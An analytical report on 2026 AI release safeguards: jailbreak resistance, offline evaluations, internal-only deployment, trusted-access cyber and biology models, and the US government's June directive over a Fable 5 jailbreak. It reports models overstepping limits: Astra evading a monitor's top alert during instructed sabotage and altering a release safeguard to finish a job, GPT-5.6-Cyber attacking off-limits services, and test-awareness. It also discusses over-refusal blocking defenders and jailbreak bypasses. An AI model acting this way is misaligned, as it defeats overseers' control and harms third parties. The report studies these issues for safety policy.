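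Jailbreak resistance also got worse during development, and OpenAI adjusted both models' refusals of high-risk requests in response. For example, in an outside test described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests about evading the screening of biological orders, and it refused less than earlier models tested the same way. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full public safeguards had refused throughout, so the other layers had compensated for the failure in refusal training.

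OpenAI meant its promised revision of the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards in both training and deployment and to better reflect the abilities of future models. The November ratings still used the High and Critical levels.

### Cutting tests off from the internet

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* mentions that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had found evidence of its models breaching real systems during evaluations. One remedy is to run tests without internet access. For one exploit-building benchmark, OpenAI tested Astra on an updated version that keeps the model offline throughout each run, partly to make it harder to escape the test environment. OpenAI still gave Astra web access in the laboratory tests on a browser and an operating system.

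Removing internet access protects outside websites even if no monitor recognises what the model is doing, but it makes tests less realistic. If developers replace the internet with a simulation, a capable model may notice, as Astra did in the UK AI Security Institute's test, and behave differently. Offline tests also do not reduce the risk from models that staff use for ordinary work.

Limits on access can also protect against models too weak to fall under OpenAI's monitoring rule, which applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tying monitoring to capability makes sense for attacks that only strong models can carry out, but a weak model with internet access can still cause smaller harms.

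### Keeping the strongest models internal

A developer that doubts it can release a model safely could keep the model for internal use only. This is clearly a stricter condition for outside misuse, because criminals can't jailbreak a model they can't reach. They could still try to steal it or recruit someone with access. The developer can also switch the model off without disrupting customers.

For misbehaviour by the model itself, internal use may be more dangerous than a public release, because employees can give a model access to the company's code, computing power and security systems, which an ordinary customer can't. OpenAI tested this risk by instructing Astra to sabotage copies of the company's internal services while doing a normal programming task. The sabotage included disabling monitoring and moving protected model files. A specialised monitor with access to both Astra's reasoning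 and its actions caught nearly every attempt, but Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that pages the security team.

Serious misbehaviour without such instructions appears to be rare. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's staff, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) as level 3 or higher, about half as many as for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra changed a safeguard on the release of new software to finish an urgent job. If a company ran a hypothetical million tasks a day, even this low rate would produce about 630 such flags daily for people or other models to investigate.

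The length of internal use also matters. A company may use a model internally for only weeks before a public release, but a company that never releases its best model could use it for years, including to design and test later models. A flaw in the model could then affect its successors, and the staff checking for flaws might depend on the same model for help.

A company that keeps a model internal may also face less outside scrutiny. The UK AI Security Institute's results on Astra became public in the system card released with the model. Without a release, a developer has less reason to publish a system card or give outside testers access. A developer that keeps a model internal because it is hard to control should also limit what the model can access inside the company and have outsiders test those limits.

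## GPT-5.4-Cyber and other models released with fewer restrictions

A developer can release a model to a limited group of outsiders instead of keeping it internal or offering it to everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic do this mainly for people who defend computer systems, whose work often requires help that general models refuse to give. For example, a defender may have to build an attack to check that a repair stops it.

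OpenAI's view that permissive models need a more restricted release is harder to defend when a general model is just as capable and someone knows how to jailbreak it.

### How OpenAI made and released GPT-5.4-Cyber

OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April 2026, together with its forecast about safeguards. It had trained GPT-5.4 further to refuse legitimate security work less often and to add skills, including analysing compiled software without the source code. Defenders need this skill to examine suspicious files, since malware rarely comes with its source code. Attackers can use it to look for flaws in commercial programs.

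OpenAI's trusted access programme gave users more access if they provided more evidence of who they were and what work they did. At the lowest level, OpenAI asked individuals for a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processed. Users who passed got the ordinary models with fewer interruptions. Those who gave further evidence that they worked in cyber defence could apply for higher tiers, and only the highest included GPT-5.4-Cyber. At first, OpenAI limited the model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart access to test the model's abilities and safeguards.

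OpenAI warned that it might restrict access to the model where it couldn't see how the model was being used. Examples include zero data retention, where OpenAI does not store a customer's prompts and the model's answers, and access through another company's platform, where OpenAI may not know who the user is or what the request is for.

### From GPT-5.5-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released three more cybersecurity models by November:

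| Model | Date in 2026 | Difference from the general model | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | Fewer refusals, some added skills | Vetted vendors, organisations and researchers |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | 7 May | Fewer refusals, similar ability | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version | 22 June | Fewer refusals, greater ability | Trusted defenders |
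| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 10 August | Far fewer refusals, better at some tasks and worse at others | Approved users in the Daybreak Red tier |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Better at most security tasks, by OpenAI's account | A small part of Daybreak Red |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a publicly known software flaw. When asked for a demonstration attack, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered defensive help. With trusted access, the same model built the demonstration on a practice server but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber also prepared the live test. OpenAI still blocked clearly malicious activity by users with trusted access, such as stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems.

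The May preview mainly changed the model's willingness to help. OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5 and did not expect it to do better on every test. The full version was both more willing to help and more capable. *Daybreak* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the full version built working exploits for 39.5% of the known flaws in the ExploitGym test, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5.

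In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers of Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the screening that normally blocks security requests. Daybreak Red gives them the specially trained models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI then measured how often each combination responded to requests for advanced and sensitive work, such as chaining exploits together or getting round login checks:

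| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the screening made almost no difference because Sol itself declined nearly all of these requests. OpenAI could get a model to help with them only by training it differently. OpenAI chose requests from the riskiest end of legitimate work, so the 2.0% doesn't show how useful Blue is for everyday defence. The 95.0% is the share of requests the model responded to, not the share of attacks that would work.

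In one of OpenAI's published examples, the August model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, agreed to write a tool that GPT-5.5-Cyber had refused to write. The tool bypasses a Mac's protection for stored secrets and reads data saved by the browser. A tester might need it to show a client what an intruder could take, but a thief could use it to steal the same information.

Special training made GPT-5.6-Cyber better than Sol at some tasks but not all. It outperformed Sol at building exploits in ExploitGym and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on a test that also graded written reports, which OpenAI attributes to the model sometimes writing shorter reports. On ExploitBench, a harder exploit-building test, Sol did best within the standard limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600.

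OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets that a researcher has authorised. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports results from a test much like the earlier one for Astra, with off-limits services nearby that are deliberately easy to break into. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked these services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. It never attacked them when given the instructions. A model trained for offensive work can still stay within limits. But this training protects against misbehaviour by the model much more than against misuse, because a dishonest user can list the victim as an authorised target.

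The new model has the same Critical rating as Astra. OpenAI released it to selected Daybreak Red customers, who by default can send programmatic requests only from approved networks. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) attributes the limited release to concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

### Anthropic's single model with two sets of safeguards

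In June, Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and switched off some of Fable 5's classifiers in Mythos 5. Anthropic does not train a separate cybersecurity model.

One advantage of this arrangement is that tests of the underlying model's abilities and behaviour apply to both versions, whereas OpenAI has to test each specially trained model again. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber with some test results and promised a system card later. Anthropic can also switch off only the safeguards a user needs removed. For example, it planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the cyber ones.

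However, switching off a classifier helps only if the underlying model doesn't refuse the work. Sol's 2.0% result under Daybreak Blue shows what can happen when the model does refuse.

Anthropic's release was at first much narrower than OpenAI's. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), while OpenAI was planning trusted access for thousands of people. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its programme for these organisations.

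In October Anthropic moved to a system of applications, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The three tiers, Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, all include Mythos 5.1 and the Opus and Sonnet models. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the United States government together review every new organisation in depth.

Besides an applicant's identity, Anthropic considers what the applicant does, how well it protects its accounts, and whether someone could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass on the capabilities or use them for other purposes. It can also narrow or withdraw access later.

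### Trusted access for biology

Both companies have similar programmes for biologists. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, two days after GPT-5.4-Cyber. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for it since September, according to an update in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Vetted organisations that don't need a specialised model can apply to use OpenAI's general models through the programme described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

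OpenAI also gives some institutions a less restricted service. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for legitimate researchers. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access, so it can check more than the applicant's identity. A freelance security researcher may have no comparable controls to assess.

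Anthropic said in June that its biology programme would start with a small number of researchers. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through a dedicated verification programme.

### The argument for a stricter release

OpenAI has not set out its reasoning step by step, but a reasonable reconstruction is:

1. In a general model, refusals and classifiers prevent some of the misuse that would otherwise happen.
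2. A permissive model gives up much of this protection.
3. The developer should not accept more risk from the permissive model than from the general one.
4. Checks on users, and a view of what they do, can replace the lost protection.
5. The developer should therefore release the permissive model only to users it has checked and whose work it can see.

OpenAI does not fully accept the requirement of equal risk. It acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks, but offers them because it considers the benefit to defenders crucial. This is defensible, since fixing one browser flaw can protect millions of people. But it changes the conclusion, because a developer who counts the benefits may rightly accept somewhat weaker controls.

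### How much refusals protect

Refusals stop people who ask plainly. Sol completed only 1.5% of the sensitive requests in OpenAI's test, and someone without the skill or patience to disguise a request would have got little from the model.

Safeguards are much less reliable against skilled attackers. The UK AI Security Institute often needed only hours to find jailbreaks for Sol that did not seem to reduce its abilities. Someone with a jailbreak that works throughout a long task already has something close to a permissive model.

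If jailbreaking a general model is easier than getting access to a permissive one, that can be a reason to relax the conditions on permissive models or to tighten those on general models. Suppose an expert needs a day to jailbreak the general model and a month to get an approved account under a false identity. The expert will choose the jailbreak, and stricter identity checks on the permissive model won't help. If the general model improves until a jailbreak takes two months, the approved account becomes the easier route, and the checks matter a great deal.

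The two routes also differ in how easily the developer can detect and stop misuse. A developer can fix a jailbreak within days, and failed attempts leave flags on the account. An approved user of a permissive model triggers fewer blocks, and requests that would look alarming from an ordinary customer are expected in that user's work. The developer therefore loses some warning signs and needs better monitoring than it did for the general model.

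### What a permissive model gives up

The completion rates are strong evidence that GPT-5.6-Cyber gives up most refusals on sensitive security work. It is less clear how much protection against misuse remains in Daybreak Blue. On plain requests, Blue looks almost as strict as ordinary access, with a completion rate of 2.0% compared with 1.5%. But OpenAI removed the screening and left only the model's own refusals, which had been easy to jailbreak, so a dishonest Blue user with a good jailbreak would have one fewer safeguard to get past.

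Blue therefore gives up more protection than the half-point difference reflects. The same is true of any programme that turns off classifiers for approved users of a general model. Measuring the loss would require testing the model with known jailbreaks and the classifiers off, then comparing the results with those under ordinary access.

### Whether checks on users can replace refusals

Trusted access works partly by keeping the number of users small. Suppose a general model has a million users, one in 1,000 tries to misuse it, and 1% of those succeed, which makes 10 successful misusers. A permissive model completes 95% of harmful requests. If *N* is the number of approved users and *q* the share of them who try to misuse the model,

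successful misusers = *N* × *q* × 0.95

With 5,000 approved users, *q* can be as high as 0.21%, or about one user in 475, before the number exceeds 10. With 100,000 approved users, it can't be higher than about one in 9,500. (The numbers are invented, and each misuser tries once.)

Checks that are good enough for a small programme may be far too weak for a large one. OpenAI wants to broaden access over time and automate more of the verification, so its checks have to improve as the programme grows. The applicants are also not a random sample, because a permissive model appeals most to people who want to do what the general model refuses, and some of those people are criminals.

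An identity check deters some misuse because the police can find a named person, but it can't show what that person will do later. An honest employee may turn dishonest or be working for a client who lied about owning a system. A thief may also take over the account, which is why OpenAI began requiring individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys in September. Even when very few users are approved, others can get access. At least a few unauthorised parties did so with Mythos Preview, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai daybreak security ai* (2026), which appears to be a repost of an article from The Verge.

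A developer that can read the requests can make up for some of this by noticing when an approved tester starts behaving like an attacker. But the requests rarely prove who owns the target. In OpenAI's example of GPT-5.5-Cyber preparing a live test, nothing in the request showed that the user had permission. In June, OpenAI said it would work with business customers to give its safeguards information about the systems those customers operate or protect. A safeguard could then check whether a target is on a list of those systems, which would be much stronger evidence of permission than the user's occupation.

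Many security teams have good reasons to keep their work private, because their conversations may describe unpatched flaws and stored copies could be stolen. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Mythos models by default, but some customers with existing exemptions can keep them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned compromise in which the customer stores the data and Anthropic's automated monitoring runs on it there. This would preserve most of the privacy, though human investigators might find it harder to follow up an alert.

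Developers also see less of how their models are used when an approved company serves its own customers. OpenAI lets security companies build its models into their products, and under its June partner programme only the partners had direct access to the model. Anthropic has so far accepted applications only for services in which the approved company's staff operate the model and the customer receives a finished report or repaired code. It has not yet started reviewing products that customers operate themselves. That caution makes sense, because otherwise the person choosing the target could be someone neither Anthropic nor the approved company has properly checked.

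Checks on users can replace refusals when the group is small and the developer can see and understand its work. The case for replacing refusals is weaker when the programme is large or each approved account serves many customers.

### Specialisation, permissiveness or ability

OpenAI's April statement was about models that it had both trained for cybersecurity and made more permissive. Cybersecurity training, permissiveness, and level of ability are separate properties, and a developer needs to know which of them should trigger stricter release conditions.

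Specialisation is the weakest candidate. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general-purpose Sol on some tests. OpenAI found GPT-6 Cyber better than Astra at most security tasks, but Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps. OpenAI expected future models to surpass the best specialised models from April.

In the biology test, Mythos-class models predicted the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than dedicated protein models did, using biological reasoning alone. The viral variants came from unpublished work by the company Dyno Therapeutics, so the models could hardly have memorised the results. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so specialised models may still be better at predicting harder ones. But a rule that restricted only specialised biology models would not have covered the model that did best on this test.

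General models can also overtake restricted ones quickly. Mythos 5.1 was available only to vetted organisations, and Opus 5.5 is a general release from the same autumn. Anthropic published these scores for the two models and their successor:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, long attack scenarios | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery, finding known flaws again | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
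| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Opus 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on all three tests. Anyone who could fully bypass Opus 5.5's safeguards would therefore have had a model that was more capable on these tests than the one Anthropic had given its vetted partners shortly before.

A model's permissiveness explains the companies' release decisions better than its ability does. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same underlying ability, but Anthropic offered one to everyone and the other to a few partners. The GPT-5.5-Cyber preview differed only slightly in ability from GPT-5.5, but OpenAI restricted it to defenders of critical infrastructure. In September, OpenAI offered Astra to the public despite its Critical rating, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had the lower rating of High, remained restricted.

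Permissiveness is dangerous only in a model that can do serious harm. A developer would not need to vet the users of a fully permissive model that could barely write a working program. In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it considered the model's abilities too dangerous for wide release. Two months later, it released Fable 5 after judging its new classifiers strong enough. Restrictions based on ability have often been temporary, lasting until the developer trusts its safeguards. Restrictions on permissive models last longer because the developer has deliberately removed the safeguards that would justify a wider release.

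The most sensible trigger for stricter release conditions is the dangerous ability a user can get out of a system, including by making a serious attempt to bypass its safeguards. The conditions would then apply to a strong general model with a widely known jailbreak, even if its developer never meant it for security work, but not to a weak permissive model or a strong model with excellent safeguards.

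Developers could apply this by testing each new general model alongside their restricted one, using their best jailbreak against the general model's full safeguards. If the jailbroken general model does about as well as the restricted one, limiting access to the restricted model no longer keeps that ability from skilled attackers. The developer should then strengthen the general model's safeguards or limit its release.

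The same comparison can justify looser conditions for an older model, because an attacker gains less from an old permissive model once other available models can do the same work. When GPT-6 Cyber appeared, OpenAI began giving every Daybreak Red customer access to GPT-5.6-Cyber.

### Blocked work and unequal access

Many defenders say the present restrictions stop them from doing their jobs. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports high refusal rates across leading models. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes triggering Anthropic's new safeguards by asking for interesting patterns in the settings of git, a program for tracking changes to code. Such blocks are especially harmful in security, because a defender may be racing an attacker who uses a different model.

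Verification can quickly restore access for some people. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic's system blocked in the morning and approved within three hours. The newsletter considered the original block correct. It also suggests that early approvals went to people with public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published research, conference talks or credited discoveries of flaws. If so, approval is harder to get for students and for bank employees whose employers forbid publication.

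Organisations raise a similar complaint about who gets the strongest models. At the April launch, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI wanted clear and objective criteria instead of case-by-case choices. But OpenAI has also given its most permissive models first to small groups it chose, and by October Anthropic had opened its own programme to applications, so the companies now differ less than they did in April.

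OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to help defenders who can't get direct access. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers $1 billion in credits. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs. This gives them much of the benefit without giving them a model they can direct at someone else's system. The announcement also promised $35 million in credits for work on open-source software.

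Subsidies reduce the cost of access but don't help an applicant who fails the checks. A volunteer who maintains software that American banks depend on may be unable to examine it with the best tools because they live in a country that Anthropic considers risky. This harms the banks too. The restrictions also withhold less from attackers than they did in the spring, since anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in some simulated attacks.

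Wider access would also burden software maintainers, because finding flaws has become easier than repairing them. In the kernel of one popular operating system, GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws that could let an intruder gain greater control. Many open-source projects have only a few people to deal with such reports. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard showing that in 94% of widely used projects, fewer than ten developers contributed over 90% of the code added in a year. In June, OpenAI began paying security experts to check findings and prepare repairs before sending them to the maintainers.

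## The United States' restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026

Until June 2026, American developers decided who could use their models, often after consulting officials. That month, the United States government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6.

### A voluntary process and the launch of Fable 5

On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on how the government would examine the most advanced models before their release. Federal agencies had to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decide how much ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they gave it to trusted partners, and could work with officials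 to choose those partners.

The executive order's review process was voluntary. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes a clause stating that these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing. The process also didn't exist yet when Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, because agencies had until 1 August to design it (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*).

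The two sides disagree about what they had agreed before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who say officials had told Anthropic this launch would be the first test of the new order.

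### The directive of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards within days of the launch. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon notified Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

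The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. Shortly after 5 p.m. in Washington, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access to both models. Its older models, such as Opus 4.8, remained available.

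Lutnick relied on export law, including a power over emerging technologies that the Commerce Department had never used. It is uncertain whether that law applies to a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the model itself, and that export regulators had treated cloud computing as a service outside their rules. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on a large number of its answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the directive on these grounds, a week before the government withdrew the directive.

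The decision also involved unusually few participants. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review.

### The government's reasons

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. He didn't describe any evidence of this or explain which military uses he had in mind.

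In public, officials talked mostly about the bypass and Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in an interview with Fox Business. Anthropic's side denies that it refused to fix anything and says the first call came without details.

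Fox Business also reported the most serious claim, that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If this was true, the classifiers that justified Fable 5's general release had failed. The government never published technical evidence for the claim, and Amazon said it does not share details of its discussions with governments.

The bypass doesn't explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had access with fewer safeguards. A dispute about those users may explain it better. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic reportedly cut off a telecommunications company quickly when officials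 asked, but the expansion damaged trust. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 appeared. Officials therefore seem to have been concerned about who was getting Mythos, apart from whether Fable's classifiers worked.

### Anthropic's reply

On the night of the suspension, Anthropic said in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known. After two weeks of testing, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.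 Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access to routine defensive work and none of the abilities particular to Mythos.

Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, but some outsiders reached a similar one. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders normally need, and that the government's response was out of line with the findings.

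CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, also examined the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a simple bypass had given access to all of Mythos's capabilities.

Weaker models matched Amazon's results, which shows that those results were harmless, but someone might still have got more out of the same technique. Officials had little time to find out on 12 June, and this uncertainty could justify a short pause. Mowshowitz takes roughly this position in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, arguing that there was no real jailbreak but that the government needs the power to act and Anthropic should have taken the model down when asked. Keeping Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks is much harder to justify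 if anyone could run the comparison with other models in a few days.

Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. Every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, so withdrawing a model whenever someone finds one would stop nearly all releases. GPT-5.5, for example, stayed on the market although the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in six hours. An administration official explained the different treatment to Axios by saying that other models did not reach the level of ability Mythos had set. That distinction is sensible, but the central question is then whether the bypass let users reach that level.

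### The security professionals' letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. More than 80 people had signed by 14 June and nearly 150 by 16 June, when Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) appeared. The signatories included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and the internet pioneer Paul Vixie, according to Fortune (2026).

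They argued that the bypass only allowed secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive ability. They also said the suspension took good tools away from defenders while leaving attackers free to use others. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that they called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

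The last argument is overstated. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model, and in its Firefox test Mythos 5 succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. The letter is more convincing about the bypass, since a particular bypass can give access to only a model's ordinary abilities even if the model also has exceptional ones.

### Mythos 5 returns before Fable 5

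On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed offline. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for the trusted partners on the list, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

The government thus allowed Mythos 5, the more permissive model, back first, even though Fable 5 had more safeguards. It could examine the short list of organisations that would use Mythos 5 one by one, whereas Fable 5 would go to hundreds of millions of people it knew nothing about. For Mythos 5, checks on users took the place of classifiers. Its earlier return doesn't mean that officials considered it safer for general use.

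Lutnick's letter barely explained how Anthropic had resolved the original concerns. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the company had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. The approval could therefore have depended on user vetting, on Anthropic's promises, or on both.

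Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again the next day.

### What the retrained classifier cost

By then, Anthropic had trained an improved classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Like the 0% in OpenAI's CyberGym test, the 99% figure covers only one known attack.

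The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, that model could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. If those tests are right, an attacker blocked by the new classifier could get much the same help from Opus 4.8. The new classifier would have been worth much more if the government was right about what the bypass could do.

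Anthropic had deliberately given Fable 5 a wide safety margin and regarded the bypass as an intrusion into that margin. A developer with a narrower margin might have allowed the same requests from the start, leaving no bypass to report. If governments treat every breach of a margin as a failed safeguard, cautious developers will have more failures to explain than careless ones, which gives them a reason to set narrower margins.

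### GPT-5.6's limited first release

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick approved the return of Mythos 5. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave the models to roughly 20 customers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the government approved these customers one at a time. OpenAI made the models generally available in July, after CAISI had evaluated them.

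OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but wrote that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default. It argued that the process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI restricts its own permissive models to selected users, so it doesn't object to selection in general. But GPT-5.6 was a general model with its full safeguards, and OpenAI had rated it below its Critical threshold.

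The 2 June order had invited developers to work with the government to choose trusted partners. According to Quartz (2026), the access list for GPT-5.6 went beyond this voluntary process. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

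The delay had some benefit, because outside red-teamers were still testing GPT-5.6 during these weeks and OpenAI could fix the problems they found before millions of people had access. However, developers can get the same benefit from any staged release without officials choosing the customers.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In June, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. The scale that Anthropic proposed in July, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, was meant to fill this gap. Anthropic was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. To place a jailbreak between level 0 (none) and level 4 (critical), assessors score it on four axes:

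| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Gives expert-level results, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | Already public |

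The sum of the scores determines a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They could raise it, for example, if the jailbreak revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software or if the developer had no quick way to repair the safeguard. However, if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would therefore be at level 0. If the bypass had opened up all of Mythos 5's abilities, as officials claimed, it would score high on at least the first two axes. With the scale, both sides would have known to test first whether other available models could produce the same results, though the scale alone could not have settled this factual disagreement.

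A weakness of the scale is that it has no separate axis for whether a jailbreak works throughout a long task, although the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Fable 5 found a large difference between single answers and long tasks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a rival proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, includes such an axis. Its four axes are how widely the jailbreak works, how long a task it survives, how dangerous the resulting abilities are, and how many people can obtain it.

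CNAS also wants the government to make the assessment, through CAISI and the National Security Agency. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support Anthropic's scale and urge other developers to join. They too object to companies grading their own failures, because a company that advertises how well its models resist testers benefits from a low score. They propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer. The June dispute suggests that a government assessor could also be biased, because the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic over military contracts.

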